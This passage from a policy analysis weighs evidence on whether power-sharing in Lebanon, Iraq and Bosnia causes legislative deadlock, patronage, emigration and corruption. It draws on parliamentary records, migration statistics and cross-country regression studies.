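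The 9 percent figure is difficult to interpret without a similar count for another country, because parliaments everywhere spend time on treaties, loans and technical amendments. The classification also depends on judgement, since a law on court procedure might help businesses more than one with "jobs" in its title. LCPS's *Lebanese Government* applies a similar method to the cabinet. Of 1,567 texts published in the official gazette during the 2019 government's tenure, 86 percent were administrative and only 8 percent regulatory, but most cabinets probably issue many more appointments and permits than rules.

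Executive Magazine, a business monthly, found that Lebanon's parliament passed laws fairly steadily between 2009 and 2014. Parliament passed fewer between 2014 and 2017, when the country went more than two years without a president because the blocs could not agree on one. The constitution and its vetoes were the same in both periods, so the vetoes seem to do most harm when the parties are already badly divided. The later period also brought more than a million Syrian refugees and the rise of Islamic State, which would have strained any parliament.

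The record since then is mixed. This Is Beirut's *83 Draft Laws Submitted, Only One Passed* reports that parliament passed only one measure in a May 2025 session, a tougher penalty for celebratory gunfire. But parliament also relaxed bank secrecy that April and passed a law on failing banks in July. Foreign lenders had demanded both reforms for years, and Lebanon desperately needed their money after the collapse.

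### Beirut's rubbish

In the summer of 2015, rubbish piled up in Beirut for weeks after the main landfill closed. *Bringing the State and Political Economy Back in* traces the crisis back to 1994, when the Council for Development and Reconstruction gave the collection contract to a firm whose owner had worked with Prime Minister Rafic Hariri's construction company. By law, collection was the municipalities' job. The article argues that control of Beirut's rubbish collection was Hariri's share of the post-war spoils, and that the other leaders accepted this partly because Syria, which then dominated Lebanon, enforced their compliance.

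The contract paid the firm by the tonne collected, so it gained little from recycling. Planners had designed the Naameh landfill, south of Beirut, for 2 million tonnes, but by 2015 it had reportedly taken 15 million. It had to close, but the cabinet could not agree on a replacement. Ministers would not choose one until they had a deal on the vacant presidency, and newspapers reported that leaders were also competing for the next contract.

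This is the clearest Lebanese example of a disagreement on one issue blocking a decision on another, since a landfill has nothing to do with who is president. It also complicates the usual complaint about vetoes, because in the 1990s the same kind of coalition acted quickly when there was a contract to award. Leaders could agree on how to divide a benefit but got stuck when someone had to accept a burden.

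Rubbish crises also happen without frozen power-sharing, as in Naples in 2007 and 2008, and few people anywhere want a landfill nearby. Critics said Beirut's waste contract cost between $130 and $174 a tonne, compared with $38 in Amman, but the terms were secret and the company disputed the comparison. The article is stronger on the timing of the deadlock than on who made money, because most of its evidence for the years after 2000 comes from about 130 reports in the *Daily Star*, a newspaper that the Hariri family owned.

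### Iraq's payroll

Iraq's government employed roughly a million people in 2003, and the three-year budget that parliament passed in 2023 provided for more than four million. The population grew by about 70 percent in that time, so the share of Iraqis employed by the state rose from about one in 26 to one in 11. Clingendael describes how parties use a points system after each election to share out jobs, including many well below the level of minister. A minister who controls hiring has a strong incentive to add supporters, and the next minister, from another party, has no incentive to start a fight by removing them.

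Comparison with other oil exporters is a check on this argument, and it makes Iraq look less unusual. Libya has more than two million people on the public payroll out of a population of about seven million, around three times Iraq's rate. Kuwait employs most of its working citizens in the public sector and spends roughly four-fifths of its budget on wages and subsidies. Neither country allots ministries by sect. Where the state receives the oil money, a government job is the easiest way to pass some of it on, whoever is in power. Kuwait can afford this far better because it pumps many times more oil per citizen.

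War is another reason for the growth. Iraq's governments after 2003 had to replace the dissolved army, fight an insurgency and then fight Islamic State. The 2023 budget included about 238,000 places for the Popular Mobilisation Forces, an umbrella for mostly Shiite militias that grew out of the war against Islamic State. Party patronage shaped who got these jobs, but the militias had also fought on the government's side.

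The most notorious payroll abuse is the hardest to explain by quotas. In November 2014 Iraq's prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, announced that investigators had found 50,000 "ghost soldiers" in four army divisions, men who drew pay without serving or who did not exist. At $600 a month each, they would have cost $360 million a year. His predecessor, Nouri al-Maliki, had promised in 2010 to share the security posts with a rival bloc, but according to Clingendael he then rejected all of its candidates for defence minister. He kept control of the armed forces himself, and the number of ghost soldiers grew during that time. Afghanistan's army, also built quickly with foreign money, had the same problem.

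Budget delays are easier to connect with coalition bargaining in Iraq. Parliament passed no budget for 2014, 2020 or 2022, and ministries again relied on monthly instalments based on past spending, which covered salaries but held up new projects. In 2022 the cause was a year-long struggle to form a government. Parliament needs two-thirds of its members present to elect a president, so a bloc with just over a third of the seats can stop the process by staying away. But the main dispute that year was between two Shiite camps, and since any large faction can use the quorum rule, it is not quite a protection for a particular community.

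Iraq's 2014 budget failed during a dispute with the Kurdistan Region over oil exports, which fits the criticism of power-sharing better than the lack of a budget in 2020. The government had already resigned after mass protests and the oil price crashed that year, so a budget would have been difficult under any constitution.

Many Iraqis blame the system itself. *Conflict Mitigation versus Governance* reports a 2021 online survey of 8,786 people about trust in government. On average, 23.7 percent said the government would have to abolish *muhasasa* completely to win their trust. The researchers recruited through Facebook pages, so angry and politically active people were probably over-represented. According to the article, corruption and poor services are not unique to Iraq or the fault of power-sharing as such, but the system helps them last.

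Payroll records would allow a better test. Ministries change hands between parties after elections, so researchers could check whether new staff come from the minister's home province or party, and whether hiring jumps when a new party takes over. If hiring rose equally in every ministry when oil prices rose, oil would be the better explanation.

### Bosnia's many governments

Bosnia has about three million people and fourteen governments: one for the state, one for each Entity, one for each of the Federation's ten cantons and one for the Brčko District. Below them are 143 municipalities. Dayton and the 1994 agreement that set up the Federation created most of these layers so that each people could govern itself somewhere. The duplicated ministers and offices are a direct cost of group self-rule.

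The cost of Bosnia's layers of government is easy to exaggerate. Public wages take somewhat over a tenth of GDP, well above the share in North Macedonia, which also shares power, but no more than in Croatia, which has no such layers. Most of the money goes to teachers, nurses and police officers, and a single government would still need to pay most of them.

TRENDS Research gives examples of how parties use public money. The Republika Srpska's development bank favoured companies owned by officials and their families. A Federation energy minister granted about $8 million between 2006 and 2010 to businesses whose owners had donated to the ruling parties. Both Entities also paid disabled war veterans more than civilians with the same degree of disability, so nationalist parties could present themselves as the veterans' protectors.

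These examples are second-hand, and the article is careless in places. It says about 90 percent of people in the Federation have no health insurance, then gives coverage rates of 64 to 100 percent for individual cantons. The veterans' benefits are well known, but Croatia also treats its veterans generously, and veterans' associations are a powerful lobby there. The war seems to explain the benefits better than the constitution does, although ethnic parties in Bosnia have an extra reason to defend them.

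The best evidence of the effect of vetoes comes from the European Union's growth plan for the Western Balkans, which offered Bosnia about €1 billion in grants and cheap loans in return for an agreed list of reforms. The European Commission approved the other five countries' lists in October 2024. Bosnia's state, Entity and cantonal leaders could not agree on a list, and in July 2025 the Commission cut the country's share by about €108 million. Bosnia submitted a list that September, and the Commission approved it in December.

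This Bosnian case is rare because the rule, the delay and the financial loss are all on record. The loss was about €35 per person, though the year without the reforms may have done more harm. Bad relations between the leaders were also partly to blame, as Republika Srpska was in open conflict with the state that year over the criminal conviction of its president, Milorad Dodik.

Appointments stall as well. Bosnia took fourteen months to form a state government after the 2018 election, largely because Serb and Bosniak leaders disagreed about cooperation with NATO. But Bosnian politicians can act quickly when they all want something. In early 2024, with EU leaders about to decide on opening membership talks, parliament passed laws on money laundering and conflicts of interest that had been stuck for years, even though the vetoes had not changed.

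## Migration records and surveys: the departure of the young and skilled

Bosnia and Lebanon have certainly lost many young people, and Lebanon and Iraq have lost many of their doctors. Critics of power-sharing blame quotas and vetoes, which they say leave citizens without reliable electricity, fair courts or jobs that do not depend on a party's help. It is unclear how many of these emigrants would have stayed under a different constitution, because several countries without frozen power-sharing have lost people about as quickly.

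### Counting people who have gone

Researchers have four main sources on emigration, and each has a serious gap.

| Source | What it records | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Censuses | Residents on a given day | Families may list relatives who live abroad |
| Registers and residence permits abroad | Arrivals in another country | People who travel on a second passport or without papers |
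| Border counts | Every entry and exit | Emigrants, tourists and refugees look the same |
| Surveys of intention | What people say they would like to do | Most of them stay |

Power-sharing makes census data harder to obtain. If a constitution gives each community a fixed share of posts, a census could show that a community's share is too large, so its leaders have a reason to avoid one. Lebanon held its last census in 1932. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report — Lebanon* (2026), people who did not register in it, and their descendants, still lack citizenship rights.

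Iraq held its first nationwide census in 37 years in November 2024. ABC News' *Iraq's population grew to 45.4 million according to the first survey* reports that the federal court ordered officials to leave out questions about ethnicity and sect. Minorities feared that proof of their decline would cost them influence and money. The final count was 46.1 million, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq’s final national census* (2025). The census covered only people inside Iraq, and 964media reports that the government plans to count Iraqis abroad later.

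Bosnia's only census since its war was in 2013, and Republika Srpska's authorities rejected the result, saying it included people who lived abroad. Bosnians do not have to report moving abroad. The Agency for Statistics of Bosnia and Herzegovina's migration release for 2025, *Internal Migration in Bosnia and Herzegovina for 2025* (2026), covers only moves within the country, of which it counts 29,637.

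### Wanting to leave and leaving

The most quoted figures on emigration come from surveys of whether people intend to leave. In a 2021 survey by the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), 47 percent of Bosnians aged 18 to 29 said they were thinking of leaving, temporarily or for good. That is about 269,000 people, according to *Bosnia losing many young people to emigration over poor education, work prospects* (Sito-Sucic, 2021). But UNFPA's *Citing poor life quality, almost half of young people* (2021) estimates that only 23,000, or 4 percent of the age group, had taken concrete steps to leave.

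Health workers in countries without power-sharing show a similar gap between wanting to leave and leaving. *Physician migration at its roots*, a study of Romanian medical graduates, cites estimates that 20 to 40 percent of health workers wanted to work abroad, while annual departures from the new EU member states rarely exceeded 3 percent of the health workforce. Both figures could be right, since 30 percent of the original workforce would be gone if 3 percent of it left each year for ten years and nobody returned. Surveys of intention greatly overstate how many people will leave in the next year, but they may be a reasonable guide to departures over the next decade.

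In *Migration intentions and their impact on healthcare workers*, Abou-Abbas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) found that 70 percent of surveyed staff at Beirut's largest public hospital planned to emigrate, but the question asked about "the future" without giving a date. Only 120 of 550 eligible staff replied, and those who wanted to leave may have been more likely to reply. The survey also dates from 2022, when Lebanese salaries had lost most of their value, and it could not include staff who had already left.

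### Bosnia's emigrants before, during and after the war

About 1.7 million people born in Bosnia live abroad, according to the World Bank's *International Mobility as a development strategy* (2024). The Bank ranks Bosnia's emigration rate second highest in the world, after Syria's, among countries with at least a million people.

More than half of these emigrants may have left for reasons unrelated to the war or Dayton. United Nations estimates put the number of Bosnian-born people abroad at 862,000 in 1990, before the war. Many had probably moved to Croatia or Serbia when all three were republics of one country, and were counted as emigrants once Yugoslavia broke up. The number rose by about 511,000 between 1990 and 1995, and by another 280,000 between 1995 and 2019. The last figure understates postwar departures, because returning refugees and deaths among older emigrants lower the total.

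Records from destination countries give a better picture of recent departures. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Cost of Youth Emigration from Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2021) uses data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Between 2013 and 2017, an average of 36,800 people a year moved from Bosnia to OECD countries and about 18,600 returned, a net loss of about 18,200 a year. Annual departures rose from 28,000 in 2013 to 44,700 in 2018.

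Eurostat's count of first residence permits issued to Bosnians in EU countries rose even faster, from 17,000 in 2013 to 57,000 in 2019. Work has been the most common reason for a permit since 2017. Some of the increase is probably an artefact of Croatia joining the EU in 2013. The count also leaves out Bosnian Croats with Croatian passports, who can live anywhere in the EU without a permit.

Estimates of Bosnia's population also differ widely. The country's Academy of Sciences and Arts puts it at 2.90 million in 2023, about 627,000 fewer than in the 2013 census, according to N1's *Bosnia's population has shrunk by 18% since 2013* (2025). The Prague Process, an intergovernmental migration forum, cites the World Bank's figure of 3.16 million for 2024 in its profile *Bosnia and Herzegovina*.

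The OECD's net outflow would account for only about 182,000 of the 627,000 decline over ten years. Some of the rest moved to Croatia and Serbia, which were not OECD members, and deaths also outnumbered births. The 2013 census may also have overcounted the population. A labour force survey that year put it about 480,000 lower. If the survey was more accurate, much of the apparent decline since 2013 consists of people who had left before the census.

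More than 80 percent of Bosnian emigrants in OECD countries are between 25 and 64, compared with 60 percent of people in Bosnia. The emigrants are about as educated as Bosnians at home, with roughly one in five holding a degree, so the World Bank plays down the idea of a brain drain. But these figures date from 2015, and a large share of the emigrants counted went abroad as refugees in the 1990s, so the figures are weak evidence about graduates who left later.

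Bosnian emigrants mostly find low- and middle-skilled work, often below their qualifications. In Bosnia, employers report staff shortages in the wood, metal and chemical industries, and almost half of firms said in 2021 that emigration had left them short of workers. A few emigrants are returning. Kadunić (2025) relies mostly on individual stories to describe Bosnians moving back from Germany as living costs there rise.

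### Lebanon before and after the collapse

Emigration from Lebanon was high long before the banks failed. The World Bank reported in 2015 that about 15 percent of Lebanese, and 44 percent of those with a degree, had emigrated by 2010. The second figure probably includes many who studied abroad after leaving, so it overstates how many graduates of Lebanese universities left.

Among Lebanese emigrants with a university education, 27 percent had studied engineering or technology, another 27 percent management and business, and about 11 percent medicine. The World Bank plausibly attributes their departure to a shortage of jobs. About 23,000 people joined the Lebanese labour force each year, but the economy added only 3,400 jobs a year between 2004 and 2007. One study covered Lebanese aged 18 to 35 who emigrated between 1992 and 2007, nearly all of them in peacetime. The share of men with jobs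 rose from 61 percent before departure to 91 percent afterwards.

Most recent estimates come from Information International, a Beirut research firm that counts citizens who leave the country and do not return within a given period.

| Period | Lebanese who left | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34,502 | Asharq Al-Awsat |
| Mid-December 2018 to mid-December 2019 | 66,806 | LBCI |
| 2019 to October 2022 | 205,860 | *Medical demography in Lebanon* |
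| 2016 to 2024 | about 640,000 | Hamdan |

The figures come from Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese Emigration Reduces Unemployment, Strengthens Economy*, LBCI's *Alarming figures of Lebanese leaving Lebanon* (2020), *Medical demography in Lebanon* and Hamdan, in *Lebanese emigrants and NGOs*. The third row covers the economic collapse, when an average of about 54,000 people left each year, some 19,000 more than in 2018. If emigration would otherwise have continued at the 2018 rate, the collapse would account for roughly 75,000 extra departures over the whole period.

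The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. If about 35,000 people a year left between 2016 and 2018, then about 330,000 must have left between November 2022 and the end of 2024, or some 150,000 a year. That period includes the war between Israel and Hezbollah, and a count that stopped in December 2024 could include as emigrants people who fled that autumn and went home in 2025. The 640,000 figure mixes flight from war with peacetime emigration, so it should not be counted as a cost of power-sharing.

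The border figure for 2025 is even less useful, because it cannot be a count of Lebanese emigrants. The Jerusalem Center for Foreign Affairs, an Israeli think tank, cites 2.63 million entries and 2.85 million exits, a net loss of more than 220,000. But Lebanon's General Security Directorate recorded that more than half a million Syrian refugees left that year, according to LBCI's *More than half a million Syrian refugees left Lebanon in 2025* (2026). If the border count included all of them, everyone else must have entered more often than they left. Renewed fighting in 2026 will make the next figures just as hard to interpret.

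Doctors are the best-documented group, although the numbers are poor. *Exodus of Lebanese doctors in times of crisis* reports that the president of the doctors' association warned in 2021 that more than 2,500 had left, most of them aged 35 to 55. *The Lebanese Healthcare Crisis* cites a range of 1,000 to 15,000, but the upper figure must be wrong because it is about the size of Lebanon's entire medical profession. Abou-Abbas and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of health professionals emigrated. Department heads at the Beirut hospital told them that staff losses since 2019 had closed departments and increased the workload of those who remained.

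Lebanese doctors were already leaving in large numbers before 2019. About 40 percent of graduates of Lebanese medical schools were practising in the United States in 2004, a year of peace and economic growth. Lebanon's medical schools prepare students well for American careers, so many would probably have left even if the country had been well governed.

Nurses went mostly to the Gulf. A 2007 study that Abou-Abbas and colleagues cite found that one in five had emigrated because of difficult working conditions and limited autonomy. The evidence on teachers is thinner. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon Endures Severe Wave of Human Capital Flight* (2021) lists education and banking among the hard-hit sectors. It also reports that about 200 doctors at the American University of Beirut and its hospital had left or taken open-ended leave.

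### Iraq's missing doctors

Iraq has no count of its emigrants, so the most widely cited figures cover only doctors. *Job satisfaction and turnover intention among Iraqi doctors* notes that many publications put the number who fled after the 2003 invasion at around 20,000, and that all such figures are estimates.

Most of these doctors were escaping violence, as gunmen and kidnappers targeted doctors and scientists after 2003. *Perceptions, experiences and expectations of Iraqi medical students* (Lafta, Al-Ani and colleagues, 2018) describes the killing and kidnapping of doctors as commonplace, and says that the invasion accelerated an emigration already under way. In the 1990s, doctors had left because of sanctions, poverty and persecution under Saddam Hussein. Counting the 20,000 as a cost of *muhasasa* would require showing that sharing out offices caused the violence, and most of it began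 before any power-sharing cabinet had governed for long.

More recent emigrants have left for mixed reasons. The Council of Europe's *Iraq*, a set of slides on Iraqi migration, says that many young, educated people move to Europe for economic reasons. The title of *Intersecting Drivers of Iraqi Emigration* (2025), a report by the UN migration agency, IOM, lists security, the economy and environmental stress. Emigration has not shrunk Iraq's population as it has Bosnia's, and the number of Iraqi residents is still growing quickly. Nearly 60 percent of them are between 15 and 45.

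### Would they have left anyway?

If frozen power-sharing drives people out, Bosnia should lose people faster than similar countries. Censuses in Croatia, Serbia, Albania and Bulgaria allow a rough comparison.

| Country | Period | Change in population (percent) | Average per year (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, Academy estimate | 2013–23 | −18 | −1.9 |
| Bosnia, World Bank figure | 2013–24 | −10 | −1.0 |
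| Albania | 2011–23 | −15 | −1.3 |
| Bulgaria | 2011–21 | −11 | −1.2 |
| Croatia | 2011–21 | −10 | −1.0 |
| Serbia | 2011–22 | −8 | −0.7 |

Bosnia's population decline is a clear outlier on the higher estimate but ordinary on the lower one. These figures reflect births and deaths as well as migration. Much of Bulgaria's decline came from an ageing population, whereas nearly all of Albania's came from emigration, so Albania may have lost people to emigration as fast as Bosnia did. None of the four comparison countries has vetoes like those in Bosnia's Dayton agreement.

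Croatians and Bulgarians can also move freely within the EU, whereas Bosnians need permits and might have emigrated in much greater numbers without that barrier. Many Croatian medical students wanted to leave too. *Emigration-related attitudes of the final year medical students in Croatia* (Kolčić, Čikeš and colleagues, 2014) found that 35 percent were ready to emigrate for good around the time Croatia joined the EU. In a later study of one Croatian medical school, *Tendencies towards emigration and their association with introversion and ethnocentrism*, a quarter said they were very likely to go.

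Higher pay abroad is the simplest explanation for emigration from Bosnia. Even after adjusting for prices, average wages in Bosnia are less than a third of those in Germany or Austria, and about 65 percent of those in Croatia. Bosnians began moving to western Europe for work in the 1960s, under agreements that Yugoslavia signed, long before Dayton. The rise in departures after 2013 followed easier rules for working in Germany and Slovenia, and Bosnia's constitution did not change in those years.

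People's stated reasons for emigrating depend on how researchers ask. In a 2018–19 study of young Bosnians, 85 percent of those who wanted to leave gave an economic reason: 48 percent wanted a higher standard of living, 21 percent a job and 16 percent better pay. In a 2019 survey of adults, the most common single answer was general safety, at 38 percent, followed by better-paid work at 35 percent. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy reports both studies.

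Politics probably plays some part in emigration from Bosnia. The World Bank cites research that found a strong correlation between worry about the political situation and wanting to leave, though anxious people may be more likely both to worry about politics and to want to leave. More than 70 percent of the young people in UNFPA's survey thought society was systemically corrupt, according to ANSA's *Bosnia* (2021). In its title, IOM's *Analysis* blames a lack of confidence in the future for emigration that continued while employment grew. Politics also affects pay, so people who say they are leaving for a better salary may be leaving because of bad government.

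Lebanon allows a similar comparison, using surveys from Arab Barometer, a research network that polls across the region. Abufalgha (2024), in *Migration in the Middle East and North Africa*, reports that 46 percent of people in Tunisia wanted to emigrate, compared with 42 percent in Jordan, 38 percent in Lebanon, 35 percent in Morocco and 16 percent in Kuwait. Lebanon's share was lower than those of Tunisia and Jordan, which have no sectarian quotas, even though its economy had just collapsed. Wanting to leave is common among young people in all five countries. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share was 71 percent in Tunisia and 58 percent in Lebanon.

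Among Lebanese who wanted to emigrate, 72 percent gave economic reasons, 24 percent cited corruption and 23 percent cited politics. In every other country surveyed, no more than about one in six would-be emigrants cited either corruption or politics. This is reasonable evidence that bad government adds to the pressure to leave Lebanon, but not that it is the main cause.

The desire to leave Lebanon has also varied a great deal under the same constitution. Arab Barometer's *Lebanon Migration Insights* (2024) puts the share of people who wanted to leave at 51 percent in 2007, 38 percent in 2012, 26 percent in 2018 and 38 percent in both 2022 and 2024. Another Arab Barometer report, *Half of Lebanese consider migrating*, puts it at 48 percent, with 44 percent giving corruption as the main reason and only 7 percent the economy. People in that survey named one main reason. In 2024 they could name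 several, which should have raised the figure for corruption, but it was lower. Either opinion changed quickly or the wording had a large effect, so no single survey should carry much weight.

Young Iraqis are about as likely to want to emigrate as their peers in Yemen and Libya. In a 2020 survey, 65 percent of Iraqis aged 18 to 24 wanted to leave, compared with 66 percent in Yemen, 69 percent in Libya and 77 percent in Lebanon (Rose 2020, *Lebanese tell of need for 'wasta'*). Four in five Iraqis say they need *wasta*, or personal connections, to get a job, and 83 percent say they need bribes, according to Arab Barometer's *Iraq Report* (2024). Yet the share who thought the economy was doing well rose from 26 to 42 percent between 2022 and 2024, while the *muhasasa* power-sharing system remained in place.

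### What one year's emigrants cost Bosnia

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy commissioned one of the few studies to estimate the cost of Bosnia's emigration. Its researchers estimated that educating one person cost about €20,200 through secondary school and about €29,000 through university. They put lost output at €21,069 a year for each working-age emigrant, made up of €16,319 that the person would have produced, €3,480 from lower spending, and €1,270 from lower taxes and public spending. The total for one year's emigrants was about €710 million, or 4 percent of GDP.

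That total assumes that everyone of working age who left would otherwise have had a job. The researchers acknowledge that many left because they could not find suitable work, so the €710 million is an upper limit. It also counts people who soon came back.

A more cautious calculation can use the same data but count only net departures and ask what the people who stayed lost.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
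|---|---|---|
| Net emigrants in one year | Departures minus returns | 18,200 |
| Working age | 92 percent, as the €710 million total implies | 16,700 |
| Would have had a job in Bosnia | 50 percent; the national rate is 38 percent, but most emigrants are in their prime working years | 8,400 |
| Output lost | €16,300 per worker | €136.9 million |
| Minus their own take-home pay | €5,400 per worker | €45.4 million |
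| Minus remittances | €835 per emigrant | €15.2 million |
| Annual loss to those who stayed | | €76.3 million |

The calculation subtracts take-home pay because the emigrants would have spent it mainly on themselves. The remittance figure is the €1.38 billion that Bosnia received in 2018 divided by its 1.65 million emigrants.

Each year's emigrants reduce Bosnia's GDP by an estimated 0.45 percent for every year they stay away, so after ten years of emigration at the same rate the annual loss would reach about 4.5 percent. This estimate may still be too high, since employers could replace some emigrants with unemployed Bosnians. Unemployment fell from more than 30 percent in 2005 to 14 percent in 2022, and emigration probably contributed to the fall.

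The estimate depends most on how many emigrants would have found work had they stayed. If 75 percent had, the annual loss would rise to about €122 million. If none had, the people who stayed would gain €15 million in remittances. Recent emigrants may also send home more than the average emigrant, since the average includes people who left decades ago. If they sent €2,500 each, the loss would fall to about €46 million.

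Schooling for the same 18,200 people cost between €320 million and €400 million. Adding this to lost output would count the loss twice, because a country pays for schooling to get the output later. The schooling figure, which equals about four or five years of the annual loss, is useful mainly as a check.

Remittances reach fewer households than their total suggests. In a 2015 survey, only one Bosnian household in twenty reported receiving money from abroad, which made up about a third of those households' income. That would be about 2 percent of all household income, compared with remittances of 8 percent of GDP in the balance of payments, so many families probably did not report the money. Those who did spent most of it on food, clothes and other everyday needs. The World Bank now puts Bosnia's remittances at 10 percent of GDP, compared with 9 percent in Albania and Serbia and 3 percent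 in North Macedonia, which also shares power.

Only emigrants who would have stayed under a different constitution count toward the cost of the freeze. If they were a quarter of the total, the freeze would account for about €19 million of the €76 million. The lower estimate of Bosnia's population loss matches Croatia's rate, so on that estimate the share could be close to zero. The emigrants have mostly gained. In 2015, 77 percent of Bosnian men in OECD countries had jobs, compared with 41 percent of men in Bosnia.

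### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people dissatisfied with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). If the most dissatisfied and capable people leave, those who remain may put less pressure on the leaders. In a country where parties hand out jobs, emigration could therefore help preserve the system.

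In a hypothetical electorate of 100, 40 voters want reform and 60 depend on the ruling parties. If nine reformers and one other voter leave, the reformers' share falls from 40 to 34 percent. A Lebanese student told Rose that his only friends who wanted to stay were party supporters who profited from corruption. This is one student's account, but it is consistent with Arab Barometer's figures for Lebanon in 2024, when 46 percent of graduates wanted to leave, compared with 33 percent of people with less education.

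Studies of other countries disagree on whether emigration delays political change. In *Does Emigration Delay Political Change?* (2017), Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri studied Italian municipalities after the financial crisis. To separate the effect of emigration from that of local decline, they used each municipality's older ties to particular foreign countries to predict emigration. Municipalities that lost more people had fewer young and university-educated politicians, lower political participation and more votes for established parties.

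Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz found the opposite in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), a study of Swedish emigration to the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They used severe frosts in the 1860s and distance from emigrant ports to predict emigration, and found that places with more of it later had stronger labour movements, higher turnout and more support for the left. They attribute this to the greater bargaining power of workers who could credibly threaten to leave.

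The Italian case is probably closer to Lebanon and Bosnia than the Swedish one. Swedish employers needed workers and had to offer something to keep them, but a party leader whose share of power is fixed loses little when an opponent emigrates. Emigrants can still influence politics from abroad. Toman Barsbai and colleagues, in *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* (2017), found that Moldovan communities with more emigrants in western Europe later voted less for the Communist Party. In Lebanon's 2022 election, opposition candidates did better among voters abroad than among those at home.

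Remittances could also help preserve a bad government, because families who can pay for generators and private clinics have less reason to protest. Yasser Abdih and colleagues compared 111 countries in *Remittances and Institutions* (2012) and found that those receiving more remittances relative to GDP had more corruption and less effective government. They tried to account for the possibility that bad government causes emigration, but this is hard to do fully. Money from abroad can also free a family from dependence on a party, however. In *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships* (2018), Abel Escribà-Folch and colleagues found that remittances increased protest in non-democratic countries.

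Lebanon fits neither claim neatly. Decades of emigration and remittances did not prevent the mass protests of 2019. More people left after the protests than before, but the economy collapsed at the same time, so the protests' failure may not be the reason. The thirteen reformers who entered parliament in 2022 lost influence because their bloc broke up, not because their voters had left. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the breakup came during the two-year deadlock over the presidency, although the bloc's former members later helped to elect Joseph Aoun president.

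## Cross-country statistics: does power-sharing itself worsen government?

Payrolls and contracts from one country can show that a quota is operating, but not how the country would have fared without it. Political scientists try to estimate this by comparing dozens of countries, some with power-sharing and some without. Their results conflict, partly because they define power-sharing differently and measure different outcomes. The best evidence against power-sharing concerns corruption in the first years after a war, whereas the settlements in Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq are decades old.

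### Former rebels in the cabinet

Haaß and Ottmann (2017), in *Profits from Peace*, tested directly whether power-sharing increases corruption. They looked at countries in their first five years after a civil war, between 1996 and 2010, and included only those with at least two years in a row without fighting. This gave them 70 post-war periods in 51 countries.

Haaß and Ottmann use a narrower measure of power-sharing than quotas or vetoes. They recorded when former rebels actually held cabinet posts, whereas many researchers record what a peace agreement promised. They counted 47 years with rebels in the cabinet across 13 countries. Corruption scores were missing for some of those years, so the main estimate rests on about 35.

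For corruption, Haaß and Ottmann used the World Bank's score, on which lower is worse. Their regression has this form:

corruption score = a + b × (rebels in cabinet) + the effects of natural resources, aid, income per head, democracy, ethnic diversity and population

Here b is the average difference between countries with and without former rebels in the cabinet, holding everything else in the equation equal. The estimate was −0.17, with a 90 percent range of about −0.32 to −0.02. Countries with former rebels in the cabinet therefore probably have more corruption, but the difference could be tiny. The estimate is about an eighth of the 2003 gap between Mexico and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which scored 1.28 points lower.

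The link between power-sharing and corruption was stronger in countries that depended on natural resources. Haaß and Ottmann found no clear effect where resource income was below about 8 percent of GDP. At 68 percent, roughly Liberia's level in 2003, the estimate was −0.38. Resource income was also associated with more corruption where no rebels sat in the cabinet, which fits the poor scores of oil states without sectarian quotas.

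Governments do not share power at random, and corrupt ones may be readier to buy off their enemies with ministries. Haaß and Ottmann therefore also estimated a selection model, which has two linked parts:

1. One equation predicts which governments bring rebels into the cabinet. It uses the share of the country that the war covered and whether the two armies were about the same size, along with the other variables.
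2. Another equation estimates corruption while allowing for unmeasured traits that affect both corruption and the choice to share power.

The estimated effect more than doubled, to −0.38. In the model, power-sharing governments had unmeasured traits that would otherwise have made them less corrupt, so the simple comparison understated the harm.

This correction works only if the extent of a war affects corruption solely by making power-sharing more likely, which is doubtful. A war that covers most of a country wrecks courts, tax offices and police forces, which makes corruption easier whoever governs afterwards. Haaß and Ottmann note that the fighting covered more than half the territory of several countries that shared power, including Bosnia, Liberia and Nepal. The estimated effect of power-sharing may therefore include the effect of war damage. The simpler regression has no measure of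 destruction either, so its estimate of −0.17 could also be too large.

The choice of comparison countries also matters. Haaß and Ottmann name Rwanda, Peru and Croatia as post-war countries with relatively little corruption. In all three, one side won the war, so the regression partly compares power-sharing with victory. A victor may find it easier to run a disciplined administration, even while it treats the losers badly.

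Of the three countries, only Bosnia is likely to be in the main sample. Lebanon's first five years of peace ended before the corruption scores began in 1996, and Iraq was at war for most of the period.

### Why a shared cabinet might be more corrupt

One of Haaß and Ottmann's three reasons to expect their result is that a power-sharing cabinet depends on a small circle of people. A leader with $10 million to spend on staying in office could buy the loyalty of 1,000 key supporters with $10,000 each. Split among five million voters, the same money comes to only $2 each, so a hospital would be a better use of it. A deal signed only by the government and the rebels keeps the circle small.

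A leader also has to give more to keep the support of less loyal partners. Former rebels recently fought the leader they now serve under and could do so again, whereas ordinary party loyalists have nowhere else to go and will accept less.

The remaining reason is a short time horizon. Many power-sharing cabinets are temporary and end with an election that the former rebels may lose, so ministers take what they can while in office. Haaß and Ottmann borrow this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers with bandits. A bandit who is passing through steals everything because, unlike one who expects to stay, he has no reason to let people prosper.

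A small circle and disloyal partners are plausible in a frozen settlement. In Lebanon, a party that can bring down the cabinet can demand something in return for staying in it. The short time horizon fits Lebanon badly, because party leaders there have been sure of their communities' posts for decades. By Olson's reasoning, that security should have led them to look after the economy that paid them.

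One reason the parties might not have shown restraint is that they shared the treasury. If taking $1 million from it today destroys $1.5 million of future revenue, a single ruler with a secure job would lose by taking the money. But if four equally secure parties split future revenue evenly, each loses only $375,000 of it by taking the million, so all four have a reason to take it. Secure posts would then encourage restraint only if the parties could also hold one another back. Haaß and Ottmann did not test this idea, and they did not test their own three explanations separately.

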